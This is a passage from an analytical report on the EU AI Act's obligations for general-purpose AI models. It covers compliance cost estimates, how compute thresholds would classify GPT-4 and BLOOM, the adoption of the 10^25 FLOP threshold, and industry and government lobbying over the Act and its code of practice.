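- €362,500 for five extra staff, who would evaluate the model for three months on San Francisco salaries
- about €101,000 for outside evaluators, including a 10% chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation
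- €360,000 for technical documentation and quality management

It then calculated that the total was 1.34% of an investment of about €61 million in chips, other hardware, energy and a year of staff costs. For GPT-4, with an estimated investment of €457 million, the share was 0.22%, and for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP it was 0.07%.

These percentages are probably too low. The Future Society charged the full price of the chips to a single model, although a company can reuse them. It also assumed staff costs of €41 million for every model, a figure derived from half of OpenAI's staff spending in 2022. Without the staff costs, the share for a 10^24 FLOP model rises to about 4%. The Future Society also left out the costs of data governance and the copyright summary. But even if the true share for GPT-4 were ten times higher, it would be a little over 2%, which would hardly have stopped OpenAI.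 The estimate is little help for small open-source projects because it does not go below 10^24 FLOP.

### GPT-4 and BLOOM under each scheme

BLOOM is the work of BigScience, a year-long project in which more than 1,200 researchers took part, using a French public supercomputer. Its training compute is easy to estimate. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Two of these go into making a prediction and four into working out how to correct it. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, and BigScience trained it on 366 billion tokens:

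6 × (176 × 10^9) × (366 × 10^9) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI did not publish the compute used to train GPT-4. The Future Society estimated it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 54 times as much as BLOOM's. The adopted Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which is roughly half the estimate for GPT-4 and about 26 times the compute for BLOOM.

| Scheme | GPT-4 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI and partners, July | All of Article 28b | Basic duties, unless its release counts as commercial |
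| The Future Society, September | Type-II, all requirements | Probably Type-I, some requirements |
| Commission, early October | Probably the upper class | Probably the lower class |
| Spain, 17 October | Probably basic duties for the model, stricter ones for ChatGPT | Basic duties |
| Adopted Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | General-purpose model without this presumption |

Surprisingly, Spain's proposal might well have left GPT-4 in the lowest class. The proposal aimed its threshold at the models of 2024 and 2025, defining very capable models as those that go "beyond the current state-of-the-art", and GPT-4 was the state of the art in October 2023. ChatGPT would very likely have had enough users to count as a system at scale, so OpenAI would still have needed outside testers.

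BLOOM still has duties under the Act. Freshfields explains that the Commission generally treats a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. BLOOM's training exceeded that level. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Chambers' *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI*.

### The threshold in the Act

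During the trilogues, negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP before settling on 10^25, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December deal. They kept much of Spain's plan, including basic duties for all general-purpose models and extra duties for a top class. Models above the compute threshold are presumed to belong to that class, and models below it can be added. The deal has no separate class for systems used at scale, but it treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of a model's reach. Providers in the top class must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. These duties do not include the testing by approved outside testers that Spain had proposed.

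A provider can still contest the presumption, but it has to base its argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Capabilities, the measure Google preferred, can therefore still be grounds for removing a model from the top class.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act, it can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

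Meanwhile, the threshold has become a worse measure of capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, matching GPT-4 two years later would take about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, not much more than BigScience used to train BLOOM. After three years it would take slightly less than 10^23 FLOP, so the Commission's guidelines would normally not treat the model as general-purpose.

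*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. A training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, though many of them may still be above the EU's threshold.

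Training compute also leaves out the computing power used to run a model after it is trained. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of them could complete it until the testers allowed them to use at least 30 million tokens, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Kaplan discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss accounts for improvements in algorithms. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

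The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. If it lowered the threshold to 3 × 10^23 FLOP to keep up with more efficient training, BLOOM, a model from 2022, would also fall into the top class. BLOOM's provider would then have to prove that the model is too weak to belong there.

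## Lobbying by technology companies and start-ups

Companies that build AI models had far better access to EU politicians in 2023 than civil society did. The companies' papers show what they wanted from the law, but it is much harder to tell whether their lobbying changed it. Most of the evidence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence and wants the EU institutions to restrict large technology companies' access. Others can check its counts because they use public registers, but its conclusions about influence need more caution.

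### Who got the meetings

According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI that year. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google had ten meetings with commissioners or their advisers.

Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI in 2023 up to 12 October. Two-thirds of them (185) were with industry and trade associations, compared with 56% in 2019 to 2022, and about a tenth were with civil society. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when Benifei and Tudorache proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Of the 277 meetings, 225 took place before Parliament's vote in June and 52 after it. There is no separate figure for July to September, but Corporate Europe Observatory reports that meetings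 with the Commission peaked in June and July.

The figures for Parliament come from Parltrack, a project that collects data from Parliament's website. Corporate Europe Observatory searched almost 13,000 meeting entries from 2023 for mentions of AI in any language. This method would miss a meeting listed as "digital policy", even if the AI Act was the only topic, and would include a meeting about AI in hospitals, even if it had nothing to do with the Act.

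The disclosure rules at the time also left gaps in the record of meetings. Until the autumn of 2023, Parliament required only committee chairs and the members steering a law through Parliament to publish their meetings with lobbyists. The Commission published the meetings of commissioners, their advisers and its directors-general, but not those of lower-ranking officials, who do much of the drafting. The actual number of meetings was therefore probably higher than the published number, but it is not known whether including the missing meetings would raise or lower industry's share.

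A larger gap is that neither count includes lobbying of national governments. After the June vote, a lobbyist who wanted to change the Council's position had good reason to visit a ministry in Paris or Berlin, so the counts cover little of the lobbying that may have mattered most in the third quarter.

"Industry" also covers companies that had opposing aims. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, notes that the creative sector supported rules for foundation models because it wanted developers to disclose their training data. A publisher asking for stricter copyright rules would presumably count as industry, as Google does, but publishers probably don't account for much of industry's seven-to-one advantage over civil society at the Commission.

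On 8 September, Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl reported that the digital sector's yearly spending on lobbying in Brussels had risen from €97 million to €113 million in two years. According to *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023), the total covers 651 companies and associations. The ten largest spent €40 million, including €8 million by Meta. The true total is probably higher, because organisations declare their spending in ranges and the researchers used the lower end.

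However, these budgets cover all EU digital policy, and nobody has worked out how much was spent on the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* links the increase to Parliament's plans for general-purpose AI, but the dates do not fit well. Apple's reported increase from €3.5 million to €7 million, for example, took place between 2020 and 2022, before Benifei and Tudorache made their proposal in March 2023. Euro area prices also rose by more than 10% over those two years, so inflation explains a good part of the growth. The two groups have since put the yearly total at €151 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*.

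### What Google, Microsoft and Meta wanted

Corporate Europe Observatory used a freedom of information request to obtain papers that the three companies had sent to member states during the trilogues. The papers come from the Swedish government, so they do not show what companies told France or Germany in private.

In early September Google wrote that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when somebody uses them for a high-risk purpose. Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's, which it thought would class many harmless general-purpose systems as high-risk. But it wanted to delete the references to independent experts from the rules for foundation models, even though Parliament had not made such experts compulsory. It also wanted to exempt models that a company does not put on the market.

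Microsoft, Google and Meta all opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training data. Microsoft called it disproportionate, Google called it unnecessary and hard to implement, and Meta argued that copyright did not belong in the AI Act. Google and Meta objected to reporting on environmental impact, while Microsoft wanted the rules to deal with energy efficiency instead. Microsoft also proposed limiting the transparency rules to images, audio and video, and Google proposed limiting them to deepfakes. Either change would have excluded text written by chatbots.

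Meta sent governments its own 134-page version of the four-column table, with Meta's wording and reasons in the fourth column. Such a document is useful to officials who have hundreds of rows to settle, and few campaign groups could afford to produce one. But nobody has shown which of Meta's sentences, if any, a government adopted.

Corporate Europe Observatory also accuses Microsoft of having inside knowledge of Spain's three-tier plan. In a paper dated 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan, Microsoft asked negotiators to regulate only the most capable models. Microsoft may well have heard about the plan early, but the paper does not prove it, because Google had made a similar request at the start of September and The Future Society had published a tiered scheme on 27 September.

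### Support from Washington and the trade associations

The US government sent European policymakers a non-paper with suggested edits in August. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Politico, reports that one edit would have required the experts who check foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent. *EU’s AI policy will only benefit ‘Big Tech’, US warns*, an October Bloomberg article republished by the Borneo Bulletin, describes a State Department analysis with line-by-line edits, which may be the same document. The State Department found some of Parliament's terms vague and preferred rules on how people use models to rules on how companies develop them. It also warned that compliance costs would favour large companies and could drive jobs and investment out of Europe.

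Fifteen trade associations published *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) on 29 September. The signatories included the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, the software group BSA, and French, German, Italian, Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian associations. They wanted rules for foundation models only in high-risk applications, a shorter list of high-risk uses, no overlap with copyright and data protection law, and support for open source. They also asked that developers be allowed to forbid high-risk uses or limit their liability for what customers do. The Council's draft already offered a version of the option to forbid high-risk uses.

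CCIA Europe, the association that led the group, timed the appeal for the following week's trilogue, according to its press release *AI Act* (2023). The appeal came too late to affect the note Spain had sent to the governments on 25 September.

### The European companies' case

On 30 June, more than 150 executives, investors and researchers published an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, to the three EU institutions. The signatories included the heads of Siemens and Renault, the chairman of Airbus, the three founders of the French start-up Mistral AI, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. They wrote that Parliament's draft would heavily regulate foundation models regardless of their use, and that innovative companies might leave Europe as a result.

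The signatories accepted safety tests before release, labels on AI-generated content and a duty of care in developing models. But they wanted the law to contain only broad principles, with an EU body of experts working out the details with industry.

Dragoș Tudorache replied that the signatories had "not carefully read the text" and were reacting to a few people with a vested interest, according to The Next Web (2023). Techzine's *150 European companies write open letter on dangers of AI Act* reports that he also argued the draft already offered what the signatories were asking for. He was right that the two sides agreed on testing and labelling. But Article 28b set out detailed duties rather than broad principles, so an executive could have read it carefully and still objected.

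The companies' best argument was that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller projects. If documentation and quality management cost €500,000 for any model, that would be 5% of the cost of a €10 million project but only 0.1% of a €500 million one. The Future Society's later estimates showed the same pattern. The German AI Association's *Towards the finish line* (2023), a July paper on behalf of more than 400 mostly small companies, added that large American firms could cope with any regulation and might even welcome it as a "moat" against new competitors.

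This is a good reason to give small developers lighter duties, but a much weaker reason to exempt all foundation models, because tiers would solve most of the problem. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association, cited costs of well over €300,000 for a company with 50 employees. That figure was for bringing a single AI product to market, so it is of little use for estimating what regulation would cost a model's developer.

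Exempting developers could also hurt other small companies. One example in the German AI Association's paper is super.AI, which uses GPT-4 to extract information from documents such as invoices. The company complained that it would have to hope OpenAI complied with the law in time, and that it did not know what would happen if OpenAI failed to. But super.AI would depend on OpenAI under any version of the Act, and if OpenAI had fewer duties, super.AI would have less information and more to check itself.

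The association did propose some duties for developers, including transparency, cybersecurity tests and standard tests of a model's behaviour, supervised by a certification authority. Jonas Andrulis, the chief executive of Aleph Alpha, was more critical. He argued in the same paper that a developer cannot reduce risks or judge bias in its data without knowing what customers will use the model for. That is partly true, since a bias against older applicants matters in a hiring tool and hardly at all in a program that reads invoices. But customers who cannot see the training data are no more able to judge its bias.

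Mistral was a few weeks old when its founders signed the open letter. It had already raised €105 million, and over the summer it opened a lobbying office in Brussels, according to Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Its EU relations were run by Cédric O, an adviser who had helped found the company. He had been France's digital minister until 2022 and was close to President Emmanuel Macron. O had helped start the letter and wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which was also lobbying on the Act, publicly objected to a former minister lobbying on his old subject.

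### Lobbying or industrial policy?

The open conflict came after September. A deal on tiers looked possible after the fourth trilogue on 24 October, and on 5 November Spain presented a draft that included audits for the most powerful models. Four days later, in the Telecom Working Party, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, according to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023). Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early.

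Germany, France and Italy then proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties, in a joint paper, according to a Euractiv article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023). They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Google, Microsoft and the 15 associations had been making this argument for months.

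Governments could have taken the idea of regulating uses from the Commission's 2021 proposal rather than from the companies. France and Germany also had their own reasons to favour it. Meyer points out that the German government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, which SAP and Bosch had funded, and that France had Mistral. After French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October, the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly" rules that would include general-purpose AI.

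France's change of position suggests that having a promising company at home changed its interests. During its Council presidency in 2022, when Cédric O was digital minister for most of the term, France proposed duties for general-purpose systems. Mistral's founders started the company in 2023, and by that autumn France opposed binding duties for the developers of foundation models. The 2022 proposal may not show what France itself wanted, however, because a presidency writes compromises for all governments.

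Lobbying is hard to separate from industrial policy here, because Mistral and Aleph Alpha pressed governments that already wanted them to succeed. Mistral probably made the French position firmer and gave it better arguments, but the French government might have reached a similar position without it. There is less evidence that Google, Microsoft or Meta brought about the change. They had asked for much the same thing, and they benefited when the French and German governments wanted it for other reasons.

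The adopted Act allows a second test, because it shows which demands failed.

| Demand | Made by | Did the Act meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for foundation models only in high-risk uses | Google and the 15 associations | No, duties apply whatever the use |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft and Meta | No, providers must publish a summary of their training data |
| No compute threshold | Google and the European AI Forum | No, but providers can contest the result |
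| No compulsory outside testers | Google | Yes, providers can do the testing themselves |
| A code of practice developed with industry | Google | Yes, but as a way to meet binding duties |
| Codes of conduct without initial penalties | France, Germany and Italy | No, the Commission can impose fines |

Companies therefore lost on the main question, whether the law should regulate models at all. Days before the deal, Jascha Bareis had feared in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that they would win. But Parliament refused to give way. Even Axel Voss, a German conservative who in the spring had opposed classifying systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, rejected the three governments' plan because it lacked minimum standards on transparency and cybersecurity.

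The companies' clearest gain was on outside testing. Spain's October plan required it for the most capable models, and its draft of 5 November still included audits. The Commission's compromise of 19 November weakened the monitoring duties and added codes of practice. The three governments' revolt is the most likely cause, since the change came within two weeks of it. Lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably contributed to the revolt, but the American companies' part in it remains unproven.

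The 118 civil society organisations also blamed lobbying for the high-risk filter. Microsoft had suggested that providers keep their assessment and show it to authorities only on request, which is close to the September compromise. But some governments were already interested in July in dropping the notification, so this similarity does not prove influence either.

Whether lobbying "weakened" the law also depends on which earlier draft the Act is compared with. The Act gives small developers fewer duties than Article 28b would have, but it gives every developer more duties than the Commission's first proposal, which had no rules for models.

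### The code of practice

The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice, and lobbying shifted to that code. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the drafting and had pressed the Commission to weaken the code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. The companies' access is again easier to establish than their influence, but this time some of the Act's negotiators complained about the result.

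In March 2025 Benifei and other current and former lawmakers wrote to the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen about the third draft of the AI code. They objected that the draft made it voluntary for providers of the most powerful models to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and insisted that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement" (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), the draft would have let a provider skip tests for large-scale discrimination or the spread of disinformation. A code can therefore narrow a duty that companies failed to remove from the law, without another vote in Parliament.

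Meta refused to sign the finished code in July 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In the same month, managers from almost 50 companies asked for a pause in applying the Act, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The companies included Airbus, Mistral, Siemens Energy and United Internet, whose leaders had also signed the 2023 open letter. The rules for general-purpose models still took effect in August.
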